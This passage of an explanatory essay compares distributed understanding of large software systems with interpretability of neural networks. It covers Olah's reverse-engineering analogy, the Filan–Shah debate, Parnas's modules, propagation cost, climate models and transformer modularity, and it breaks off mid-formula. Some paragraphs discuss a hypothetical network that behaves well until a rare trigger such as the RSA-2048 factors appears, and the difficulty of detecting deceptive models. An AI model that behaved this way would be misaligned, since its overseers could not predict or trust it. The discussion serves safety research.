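# Distributed understanding of large software systems as a model for interpreting neural networks

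## The comparison between a codebase and a neural network

Nobody knows the whole of a modern operating system, not even the engineers who wrote it or maintain it. Yet hospitals and banks run on such systems, and maintainers regularly find and repair faults in them. The usual explanation is that engineers divide the system into parts, different people learn, document and test different parts, and the group can do what no member could do alone. Collective understanding is understanding that a group holds in this way, whether or not any one member has all of it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, have asked whether something similar could work for networks.

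The Linux kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware for all its other software, illustrates the scale of a large codebase. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changesets (packages of edits) in version 6.19, which was released on 8 February 2026. They came from a record 2,141 developers with 227 known employers. In the discussion under the article, an editor of LWN, the news site that published it, put the kernel at 19.2 million lines of C, excluding blanks and comments; a reader using another counting tool got 36.6 million lines. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 670 working days to read the 19.2 million lines. Some thirteen new versions would appear in that time if each took 70 days, as 6.19 did. Even the most prolific developer of the release, Kuninori Morimoto, accounted for only 3.2% of the changesets,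 largely through one reworking of the sound subsystem.

This kind of ignorance is older than software. The blog essay *Nobody knows how the whole system works* retells a story from Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, who in 1994 described a conference speaker lamenting that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered what knowing this would mean. It might mean knowing how to dial a number, the physics of the diaphragm and coil, or how long-distance calls are routed, how echoes are suppressed, how the satellite links work, and how the companies are financed and regulated. He came to doubt that anyone knew how their telephone worked.

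One reader of the essay added a case from 1977, when he worked on an all-digital telephone switch. His team tried to reduce a century of analogue signalling practice to a few layers of software, and failed. They then borrowed a veteran telephone engineer called George, and all day programmers went to his office to ask what happened next when one old device sent a given signal to another. The programmers could work without George's knowledge as long as they could reach someone who had it. Simon Wardley, whose warning about building things without understanding them had helped to prompt the essay, replied that an executive who never reads code relies on a chain of people who do, and that somewhere in the chain someone understands the code or people can recover that understanding. He worries that when language models write the code, there may be nobody in the chain who understands it.

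Neural networks are in that condition from the start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, done in layers. Each layer takes a list x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to the result, so its output is σ(Wx + b). The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that flow between layers are its activations, which change with the input. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists. Language models use more elaborate layers that work on the same principle.

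A training program, not a programmer, sets a neural network's parameters. It starts from random values, runs the network on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers without names or comments.

Researchers interpret a neural network by looking for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or the presence of a car. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so that features overlap in the same neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons can hold three features if their directions lie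 in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the next layer can set to zero. When two features are active together, both at strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5, and the network loses some precision. Superposition is therefore useful as long as features seldom occur together.

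To undo the overlap, researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations a as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero. People or other models then look at the inputs on which a feature's strength is high and propose a name for the feature. Researchers dispute whether the network itself uses these features.

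A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that carries out an identifiable computation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it. The search for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who start from the network rather than from a list of concepts break the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test them.

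### Parameters as a program binary

Chris Olah has taken the comparison between programs and neural networks further than most. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which he published in June 2022, compares the interpretability researcher to a reverse engineer, who works out how a program works from its binary, the machine-level file that a computer runs. The pairs below are his, with an explanation beside each.

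| Conventional program | Neural network | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters | Fixed instructions that a person cannot easily read |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture | The machinery that carries the instructions out |
| Memory during a run | Activations | A working state that changes with the input |
| Variable, or its place in memory | Neuron or feature direction | A piece of that state with a meaning of its own |
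| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | The work of finding out how the thing functions |

Olah uses the comparison to argue that people can understand a neural network at all. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. A black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten can take about 10³⁰ forms, and real inputs are far larger, so nobody can learn what a network does by trying them all. Ordinary software has the same problem, and programmers solve it by reading the code, which describes the program's behaviour on every input and is short enough to manage. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah remarks that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people have often managed to understand those eventually. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering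 a large, complicated program, and thinks anyone hoping for a short explanation or a standard recipe will be disappointed.

Olah puts features before modules. He thinks any understanding depends on being able to split the activations into pieces with separate meanings, and that modularity then makes the work easier. A statement such as y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. A program written as one gigantic function would be unpleasant to read, but one whose memory did not divide into variables would be much worse. This order matters to anyone who hopes to copy the habits of software teams, because a team can divide up the work on a system only after somebody has found meaningful parts in it.

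The table compares programs with networks but leaves out the teams that work on them. It has no row for the maintainer who remembers why a routine works as it does, the document that states what the routine should return, or the tests that catch mistakes. The interpretability researcher's counterpart is an outsider working on somebody else's binary. Linux developers are far better off, since they have source code with meaningful names and can still ask the author about much of it. Success in reverse engineering an operating system is also weaker evidence about networks than it looks, because it recovers a design that people once had in mind, whereas no one designed a network's parameters. Olah's analogy gives good grounds for treating parameters as something people can read, but leaves open whether a division of labour would work on them as it does on a kernel.

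In a short forum exchange from 2015 that touched on this comparison, a participant observed that no one person understood the Linux kernel or a modern processor any longer. Someone objected that a recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence step by step) is quite unlike a kernel, because one person can create it and then fail to understand it. The reply was that the creator is really a person together with a powerful general optimiser, and that people can make only small, simple networks by hand. Another comment said that kernels and processors are "piecewise-understandable" and neural networks are not, which drew the response that a single unit of a network is often just a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that plenty of people understand. Both sides were partly right. The arithmetic of one neuron is as easy as that of an adder on a chip, but an engineer can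 also say what the adder is for, and that knowledge lets people work on a system piece by piece.

### Filan and Shah on the laptop

Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah discussed Filan's essay "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment" in its comments in 2020. Filan wanted developers to establish, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. His approach relied on mechanistic transparency, his term for being able to say what mechanism produces a system's behaviour. Shah, who ran the weekly Alignment Newsletter, thought the research was worthwhile but doubted that it would ever screen out dangerous systems in the way Filan imagined.

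Shah said that despite his long training in computer science, he did not think he understood mechanistically how a laptop works. Laptops should be easier to understand than neural networks, because people designed them to be intelligible, have written good teaching material about them, and understand them as a civilisation. Neural networks have none of these advantages. Filan replied that he was asking only for a system to be transparent to its developers, and that as far as he knew, laptops met that standard. Shah answered that he would be "shocked" if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the gates (the elementary switching circuits on its chips), and surprised if anyone understood at that level how it boots up.

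The comparison with software depends on an idea in Filan's next reply. He wrote that nobody has to understand every gate in a laptop. People need a nearly complete grasp of the intermediate subsystems and how these combine to make the laptop work, and they can assume a uniform random rate of error for the rest and be about right. Somebody has to look after the lowest level so that others can build on it, but no single person needs to understand all the neurons of a network, or even all the intermediate subsystems.

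Shah then withdrew the laptop example. He had meant to convey that mechanistic transparency is hard, and had never claimed that one person must understand everything. Filan said that laptops seemed acceptably transparent to the companies that make them, and asked whether that was wrong. Shah said it wasn't, and that this was why he wanted to stop talking about laptops. He added that he had been thinking of something more like a laptop given to nineteenth-century scientists, though he said this overstated the difficulty.

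The two men agreed about laptops, but their difference is clearer in Shah's reply to a third participant elsewhere in the thread. That participant had pointed out that laptops did not fall out of the sky. Engineers built them up over years of research, and might build up an understanding of neural networks in the same way. Shah replied that if developers built small network modules one at a time, understood each, and assembled larger systems from them, they would have the transparency that laptop makers have. But he expected them to lose a good deal of competitiveness against rivals who trained whole systems at once. Filan's plan, as Shah read it, was to train a whole network with some pressure towards modular structure and understand it afterwards. Shah thought this was much more like having to understand a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had ever made one. A later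 comment proposed combining the approaches by training a moderately capable system whole, studying its modules, and using those modules in training a more capable one.

Shah's image fits current practice fairly well, since developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) train them end to end, but it makes their position sound slightly worse than it is. Developers chose the architecture and the training data, have every parameter, and can run the system as often as they like and change any number inside it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that no one studying biological minds has this much access, and Shah's nineteenth-century scientists would have had less too. But the system developers can access is still unexplained, whereas a laptop company starts from a design.

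### Three claims that often travel together

People who appeal to operating systems in this context tend to claim together that no individual needs to understand the whole system, that partial knowledge spread across a group can justify trusting the whole, and that developers can achieve this kind of shared understanding of frontier networks at a cost they would accept.

The claim that no individual needs to understand the whole system is the easiest to accept. Filan asserted it, Shah never denied it, and every release of the Linux kernel is evidence for it. It implies very little about neural networks. It does answer the objection that networks can't be understood because no human mind could hold hundreds of billions of parameters, since the same reasoning would rule out understanding Linux.

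It is harder to say whether the group's knowledge justifies trust, because two thousand people can each know a part well while nobody knows how the parts affect one another, or while nobody knows some parts at all. Shah raised a version of this worry. He wrote that all abstractions are leaky, so people who reason about a part through a simplified description will miss whatever the description omits, and the danger may lie there. Even programmers who use only their own code, and so presumably understand all of it, produce plenty of bugs. Filan answered that once researchers have a description of a module under which everything would be fine, they can train the module to fit the description better. He hoped that if they retrain the modules independently, the remaining errors will be uncorrelated and will reduce performance somewhat without causing a disaster. Shah suspected that abstractions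 leak because no good leak-free ones exist, in which case the retraining would not work very well. Neither offered experimental evidence. Everyday experience with operating systems supports Filan's view as far as ordinary reliability goes, since people rely on these systems with good reason even though they are full of bugs.

Shah's doubts were mainly about the effort that understanding a network would take. By his rough figures, understanding an image classifier took vastly more resources than training it, and he expected the effort to grow at least in proportion to the size of the network and probably faster. He also expected people to run short of concepts once a system surpassed them. In chemistry or protein folding, for example, a network might soon use regularities that no specialist has a word for. Filan thought the difficulty was unknown because so few people had tried. Linux does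 little to settle the question, because its developers maintain their understanding of a system that people write by hand, in increments that other people can review. Their effort is almost no guide to the effort needed to recover an understanding of a system that arrived complete.

Someone could accept the whole argument about groups and trust and still think the comparison is useless in practice because of the expense. Shah came close to this view in 2020.

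### How much understanding is enough

People who argue about whether partial understanding is "enough" tend to go wrong by not specifying what it is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making process as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as closer control or better design. On this definition, understanding depends on what people can do with their knowledge, so a team may understand a network well enough for one purpose but not for another. The definition also does not require any one person to have all the knowledge.

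Repairing a fault takes comparatively little understanding of the system. Suppose a laptop loses its sound whenever it wakes from sleep. An engineer who knows the sound driver and the part of power management that calls it can change a few lines, put the laptop to sleep, wake it and listen. She does not need to know anything about the file system, because she can observe both the fault and whether the repair worked. Much the same would be true for researchers who want to stop a model from making one known mistake, although they would have to check that the change had not broken anything else.

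Prediction requires more, because it extends to inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who knew only that such a model contained a fish detector would predict its behaviour well on anglers' holiday photographs but badly on underwater pictures. Knowing that the model also relied on fingers would correct those bad predictions. Prediction is a matter of degree, though, and a team can still benefit from predicting most of what a system will do.

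Ruling out a catastrophe is much more demanding, because it requires a claim about every mechanism in the system, including those nobody has examined. A team that had explained nine-tenths of a network's computation could repair most of the faults it met and predict much of the behaviour, but it would not know whether the remaining tenth contained something dangerous. Filan's allowance for random error does not help here. It suits laptops, whose gates are not especially likely to fail when failure would do the most harm. His own essay supplies a case it would not suit. RSA-2048 is a number so large that nobody had found its prime factors, so no system trained in 2020 could have seen them, though a system in use might one day. A network could conceivably behave well until it saw those factors and differently afterwards, which would be an extremely rare error but not a random one.

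Filan also wanted the verdict before deployment, without any failures to learn from, while kernel maintainers learn of many faults from users who run into them. Shah accepted that some judgement in advance is unavoidable when extinction is at stake, but he did not think it should come from inspecting a finished model. He wrote that once the task is to decide whether an arbitrary network is deceptive, "you've already lost", and that developers would do better to design the training so that deceptive models are unlikely to arise.

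Shah listed uses for an understanding that falls well short of Filan's standard. Researchers could train a system that is too weak to do harm but that they expect to be deceptive, then use its mechanism to show that the deception is not just a bug. They could also train small models in a given environment and look inside them for a prohibited kind of reasoning. Finally, Shah suggested a law against large systems that are not mechanistically transparent. Filan objected that this law would have little appeal if transparency barely worked, but he found the other uses reasonable.

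## How modules limit what each engineer has to understand

An engineer repairing a laptop's sound driver can ignore the file system because the two rarely affect each other. Programmers deliberately keep it that way by dividing the system into modules, parts that a person can understand and change mostly without knowing how the others work inside. They also give each module an interface, a stated set of ways other parts may use it. How much an engineer can safely ignore depends on where programmers draw the boundaries between modules and how well those boundaries prevent modules from affecting each other outside their interfaces.

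### Simon's watchmakers

The general argument for such boundaries predates most software. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system complex if it has many interacting parts and its overall behavior is hard to work out even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. He observed that complex systems are very often hierarchies, by which he meant parts within parts rather than a chain of command. For example, cells make up tissues, which make up organs, and families make up villages.

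He explained the pattern with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the group he is assembling.

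Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is one chance in a hundred that the telephone rings. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts without a call, and his chance of doing so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 groups for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but his chance of finishing any one of them without a call is 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. According to an MIT reading guide, Nancy Lynch observed that the calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. Tempus can expect to handle about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

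The parable explains how complex things come to exist, while Simon's account of how people understand them depends on near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the components within each part interact strongly with each other and weakly with those in other parts. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room soon even out, but differences between rooms last much longer. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, a person needs to know only about its room. Over a day or two, the other rooms matter too, but only through their average temperatures. In such a system, a scientist can treat a very complicated part as if it were simple. Simon observed that scientists do this all the time, and that careful ones usually avoid serious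 mistakes.

He then considered the reverse possibility, that people find hierarchies everywhere because those are the systems they can see. Complex systems without this structure, he warned, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Analysing one would require following the interactions of its elementary parts in more detail than memory or computation allows.

Simon's critics have doubted that near-decomposability is as common as he hoped. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon was relying on these being unimportant. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, suggests that many complexity theorists today would deny that social processes usually have such a structure. If they are right, the long record of success with divisible systems is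 a biased sample, and is weak evidence about whether the next complex system can be divided.

### Parnas's two divisions of one program

In software, unlike in Simon's natural examples, programmers can choose the divisions, and they can choose badly. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, remarked that the programs people most often cited as problems were already highly modular. Textbooks recommended modules but usually gave no rule for choosing them. Parnas showed how much the choice matters by dividing one small program in two ways.

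The program produces a KWIC (keyword in context) index. It takes lines of text, such as titles, and forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "Science of complexity" also yields "of complexity Science" and "complexity Science of". The program then lists the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words.

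The first division follows the program's processing steps. One module reads the lines, the next makes the shifts, another alphabetises them, another prints them, and a master control module runs the others in turn. The modules pass data through shared tables in memory. The input module packs four characters into each machine word and records where each line begins, and the later modules read those tables directly. Small-scale experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

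For the second division, Parnas began by listing the design decisions that were difficult or likely to change. He assigned each one to a single module that would hide it from the others, a principle he called information hiding. Only the line storage module depends on how the text is laid out in memory. Other modules get a character through a call such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The circular shifter handles similar calls as though it held a complete list of shifts, and the other modules work the same way whether it stores that list or computes each character on demand. The alphabetiser returns the i-th shift in alphabetical order, and its interface hides when the sorting happens.

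He then considered five changes that a later programmer might well want to make, and asked which modules the programmer would have to alter.

| Change to the design | Modules divided by processing step | Modules divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module | One |
| Packing characters four to a word | Every module | One |
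| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Three (shifter, alphabetiser, output) | One |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | At least two (alphabetiser, output) | One |

The division also affects how much a person has to read. A programmer who wants to understand the output module in the first version must learn something about the input, shift and alphabetising modules, because parts of the shared tables make sense only given how those modules work. In the second version, she needs the short list of calls that the output module makes. Parnas offered this as his subjective judgement. His example was tiny, by his own account a program that one good programmer could write in a week or two, and he had no measurements from a large system. He also acknowledged that constant calls between modules could make the second version much slower, unless programmers had a tool that merged the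 modules' code when it assembled the program.

With such a tool, the two versions might be identical as machine code. Parnas said they would still be substantially different systems, because people change, document and understand a program through representations other than the one that runs. A clean division in the source code can therefore be absent from the binary. For a neural network, developers have only the form that runs, so anyone who wants to divide it has to find the boundaries without anything like Parnas's source code.

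### Measuring how far a change can spread

Parnas counted affected modules by hand. For a system with thousands of files, researchers use propagation cost, the average share of the system that a change to one part could affect, directly or through other parts.

The propagation cost of a system with n parts is calculated from a table M, which has a row and a column for each part and a 1 wherever the part in the row directly uses the part in the column. Multiplying M by itself gives the connections that take two steps, multiplying by M again gives those that take three, and so on. Adding all these tables to M, counting each part as reaching itself, and replacing any entry above 1 with 1 gives the visibility matrix V. Propagation cost is the number of 1s in V divided by n².

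Take four parts in a chain, where A uses B, B uses C, and C uses D. The visibility matrix looks like this.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | direct | indirect | indirect |
| B | – | itself | direct | indirect |
| C | – | – | itself | direct |
| D | – | – | – | itself |

Ten of the sixteen cells are full, so the propagation cost is 10/16, or 62.5%. A change to A can affect only A, while a change to D can affect all four parts. On average, a change to one part can affect 2.5 of the four. If the same parts form two separate pairs, with A using B and C using D, only six cells are full: four on the diagonal and two for the direct connections. The propagation cost is then 6/16, or 37.5%.

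Propagation cost depends on the pattern of connections as well as their number. If A uses B, C and D directly and those three use nothing, the system has three direct connections, as the chain does, but its propagation cost is only 7/16. If D also uses A in the chain, the connections form a loop in which every part can reach every other, and the propagation cost rises to 16/16.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used matrices of this kind to compare Linux with Mozilla, a web browser that began as a company's proprietary product. The first version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was more modular than both its predecessor and Linux. The researchers called their results exploratory. The comparison with Linux is hard to interpret because a browser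 and a kernel do such different jobs. The comparison between the two versions of Mozilla is better evidence because both are browsers. It indicates that people can restructure an existing large program.

To reduce the problem of different jobs, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) later compared products that do the same job. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, they paired software from large open-source communities with equivalents from firms or small dedicated teams to test whether loosely organised groups write more modular software. They treated each source file as a part and recorded a dependency wherever a function in one file called a function in another. Solaris, the obvious commercial match for Linux, had nearly twice as many files, so they also compared a smaller version of Linux with XNU, an operating system of about the same size. Linux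 therefore appears twice below.

| Type of software | Open-source community | Firm or small team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | GnuCash, 7.74% | MyBooks, 47.14% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.25% | StarWriter, 41.77% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.62% | StarCalc, 54.31% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.18% | Solaris, 22.59% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux, 7.21% | XNU, 24.83% |
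| Database | MySQL, 11.30% | Berkeley DB, 43.23% |

The differences are large and all in the same direction. The operating systems of similar size show the same effect as the four-part examples. XNU and the smaller Linux have almost the same density of direct dependencies (0.7% and 0.6% of the possible pairs), yet a change in XNU can reach more than three times as large a share of the system. Gnumeric has a slightly higher density than StarCalc but less than half its propagation cost.

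The sample is small and not random. The researchers needed successful open-source projects and access to a rival's source code. Where a firm kept its code private, they sometimes substituted the first public release of a product that had started inside a company. Propagation cost tends to stay level or fall as a system grows, so comparisons between systems of very different sizes are unreliable. Counting function calls also misses files that affect each other in other ways, such as by reading and writing the same data.

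These figures describe how far a change could spread, which may be much further than it actually does. In the larger version of Linux, a change to one file could affect an average of 7.18% of the 6,675 files, or about 480, and no maintainer reads that many before changing one. If information hiding works, a change that leaves a file's interface alone should not spread to other files, however many call it. Propagation cost is therefore a rough guide to how much could go wrong if the interfaces failed, rather than a measure of how much anyone understands.

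A low propagation cost can rise over time. Almossawi (2013), in *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, analysed 23 releases of Firefox, the browser that grew out of Mozilla. Propagation cost rose from 4.02% in version 1.0 to 24.24% in version 5.0, then roughly levelled off. Averaged over all the releases, a change to a random file could directly affect ten other files and could eventually reach about 2,300. Almossawi included more kinds of file than the studies of matched products, so his percentages are not comparable with theirs, but he used the same method for every release and the rise is clear. Based on his experience, he thought the level was reasonable. Direct dependencies had become sparser since version 3.5, so a developer who looked only at a file's immediate neighbours would have seen an improvement.

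### Where the boundaries fail

Even a tidy dependency matrix can make an engineer overconfident, because it shows that one part uses another but not what the first part assumes about the second. Programmers call the simplified picture that an interface presents an abstraction. In 2002 the programmer and essayist Joel Spolsky proposed that every non-trivial abstraction leaks, meaning that details it was supposed to hide sometimes affect the people who rely on it. One of his examples was TCP, the protocol that delivers data complete and in order across a network that may lose or scramble it. A programmer who uses TCP can usually ignore the network. But if someone cuts the cable, no data arrives, and if the network is overloaded, the data arrives slowly. The programmer then has to know something about the network to understand what went wrong.

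Shah worried about leaks of this kind in his exchange with Filan. In everyday software, a leak usually appears as a fault or a delay, and somebody then learns about the lower layer. The module still saves work, because most programmers do not need that knowledge on most days. That saving is less useful to someone who must know in advance that no leak will cause serious harm.

Other failures start with the people who use a module. Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, says that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on everything the module observably does, whether or not its documentation specifies it. This could have happened in Parnas's program. The interface of his circular shifter specified the order in which it delivered the shifts, and he later classed this as a design error because it ruled out a version that produced them already alphabetised.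 Removing the order from the specification might not have been enough. If the module still delivered shifts in the old order, a programmer working on another module could easily come to rely on it without noticing. Someone who later changed the order would then break that other module without ever having opened it, even if the change met the interface's specification.

Many systems never had good boundaries or have lost them. In the late 1990s, Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder used the name "big ball of mud" for a program that has grown by hasty repairs until distant parts share information freely and no overall design is visible. They argued that it was the most common architecture in practice, and they treated it with some sympathy because deadlines, tight budgets and changing requirements all push programmers towards it. Organisations keep such programs running, often for years, perhaps by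 relying on tests, cautious changes and the memories of a few long-serving employees. This complicates the comparison with neural networks, because an organisation may depend successfully on a large program whose parts can't be understood separately.

### Climate models and parts tuned together

Climate modellers can identify the parts of their models, which nobody can do with a ball of mud. Some philosophers of science have argued that the modellers still cannot say which part is responsible for an error.

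A general circulation model uses equations from physics to simulate the movement of the atmosphere and oceans on a grid. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers represent their average effect with sub-models called parameterisations. The model's parts have names and known purposes, and theory or observation supports many of them. But in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued that the modularity of such models is "fuzzy" and "does not break down a complex system into separately manageable pieces".

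They had two reasons for calling it fuzzy. The first is that the modules continually alter one another's conditions while the model runs. Clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ground, which changes the temperature and the vegetation, which in turn affect the clouds. The modules therefore do not produce separate results that somebody could check before adding them up. The second is that modelers develop and test each new sub-model inside the existing model, so the sub-model's settings reflect the quirks of the parts already there. Sometimes modelers add a kludge, an inelegant fix that improves the performance of the whole for reasons nobody fully understands. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, and the earlier parts become hard to change.

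An invented example shows why tuning makes errors hard to trace. Suppose a correct model would add 3 units of warming from one process and 5 from another, for a total of 8, but the first module wrongly gives 4. Modellers can observe only the total, so they adjust the second module until it also gives 4. The model now matches the record perfectly, though both modules are wrong. If somebody then corrects the first module to give 3, the total falls to 7 and the model fits the record less well. The correction looks like a mistake, and modellers can't tell from the total alone that it was right.

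Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that modellers lack analytic understanding, the ability to say how far each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They pointed to projects in which research groups run their models on the same problem and compare the results. The organisers of an early project hoped to trace strengths and weaknesses to particular components, but according to a 1998 review, some errors remained unexplained. By the third phase of a successor project, this aim had almost disappeared from the proposals. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, later extended the point to simulation in general, arguing that parameterisation, tuning and kludging are to some extent unavoidable in complex models and that all three erode modularity.

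O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, thinks this goes too far. He notes that Lenhard and Winsberg admit modellers tracked down some errors. He also argues that comparisons between dozens of models from different institutions are a poor test of how well scientists understand their own models. His main counterexample comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, where a model gave surface temperatures that were too high when scientists started it with new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mostly to the components that produce clouds, which respond to the airborne particles in the emissions data.

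O'Loughlin argues that we can't reject the diagnosis just because the cloud components caused the error only in combination with the rest of the model. A holist could raise that objection against every diagnosis, whatever the evidence. He seems to be right. A faulty audio driver also causes problems only in combination with the rest of the laptop, and fixing the driver still works. But tracing the model's error took hundreds of runs by scientists who knew the model's history and the evidence behind each sub-model, and some errors are difficult even with that knowledge. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) returns to the dispute because several recent models gave unsuitable values for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it was hard to find out why.

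When people adjust the parts of a system together to improve a single overall result, each part may come to compensate for faults in the others. Knowing what a part is for then no longer shows whether it is doing its job correctly. Such faults can still sometimes be traced, and independent evidence helps. Climate modellers, for example, can compare a cloud sub-model with real clouds.

Training a neural network resembles tuning a climate model with very little other information, because the training program adjusts all the parameters together to reduce one measure of error. Researchers who identify a module in a network may find that the parts around it have adapted to its mistakes, and they will seldom have an outside standard for what it should have produced, as the climate modellers had with clouds. But they can change one part at a time and run the system again, which also helped at the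 National Center for Atmospheric Research, and each run usually takes far less computation than a climate simulation.

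## Whether trained networks divide into modules

Engineers who design a neural network draw very few boundaries inside it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The shared tables in the first version of Parnas's index program played much the same role.

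Propagation cost measures this openness. The transformer figures here come from a back-of-envelope calculation, not a published measurement. If a transformer's L layers are its parts, each layer can affect itself and every later one. The visibility matrix then has L(L + 1)/2 full cells out of L², so the propagation cost is (L + 1)/(2L). That is 62.5% for four layers, as in the four-part chain, and 50.5% for a hundred. No system without loops can have a higher cost with the same number of parts, because at most one of any two parts can affect the other. The larger version of Linux had a propagation cost of 7.18%.

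The figure depends only on the wiring, so it is the same before and after training. Any modules in a trained network must come from its learned weights, which may make many possible connections negligible, or from only some parts being active on a given input. Layer 40 has access to all of layer 3's output, but if layer 40's weights give that output no effect, a researcher can study the two layers separately.

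### Neurons, attention heads and experts

The obvious places to look for modules are the units that engineers built into the architecture. Early researchers studied single neurons, following a doctrine in neuroscience that treats the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron can also seem to have one meaning only because of the texts used to test it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron showed a clear pattern. With a different set of texts, the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

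Attention heads have the same weakness, according to Sharkey and colleagues. An attention layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its heads work in parallel, and each has its own pattern of how much to take from each earlier token. A familiar example is the "previous token head", which takes most of its information from the token immediately before. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found one in a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, but several other heads in the same layer also drew heavily on the previous token. The researchers traced this behaviour to a pair of components whose weights ran through several heads at once. When they removed the interaction between the two, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The network therefore had an identifiable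 part for attending to the previous token, but that part was spread across several heads.

Whole layers are too coarse a division. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers, and experiments that edit one layer at a time also suggest that a layer is not a natural unit.

Mixture-of-experts models seem more promising because engineers do divide them into parts. In place of one large block of neurons, a layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore see which experts were not used for a token. But training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce a single measure of error, and nothing in that process makes each expert handle a subject a person could name. The experts also read from and write to the same residual stream as the rest of the network. Gao, Rajaram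 and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class these models as dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero. They suggest, as an idea for later work, that leaving some experts idle on each input might still help to separate a network's computations.

### Clusters of neurons

Alternatively, the modules may be groups of neurons that nobody marked out in advance. Filan had hoped to train whole networks under some pressure towards modular structure, but also looked for structure that arises by itself. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. They then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, using an algorithm designed to keep strong connections within clusters.

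Their measure of success, the n-cut, takes the share of each cluster's total connection strength that leads outside the cluster and adds up the shares:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, outside Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

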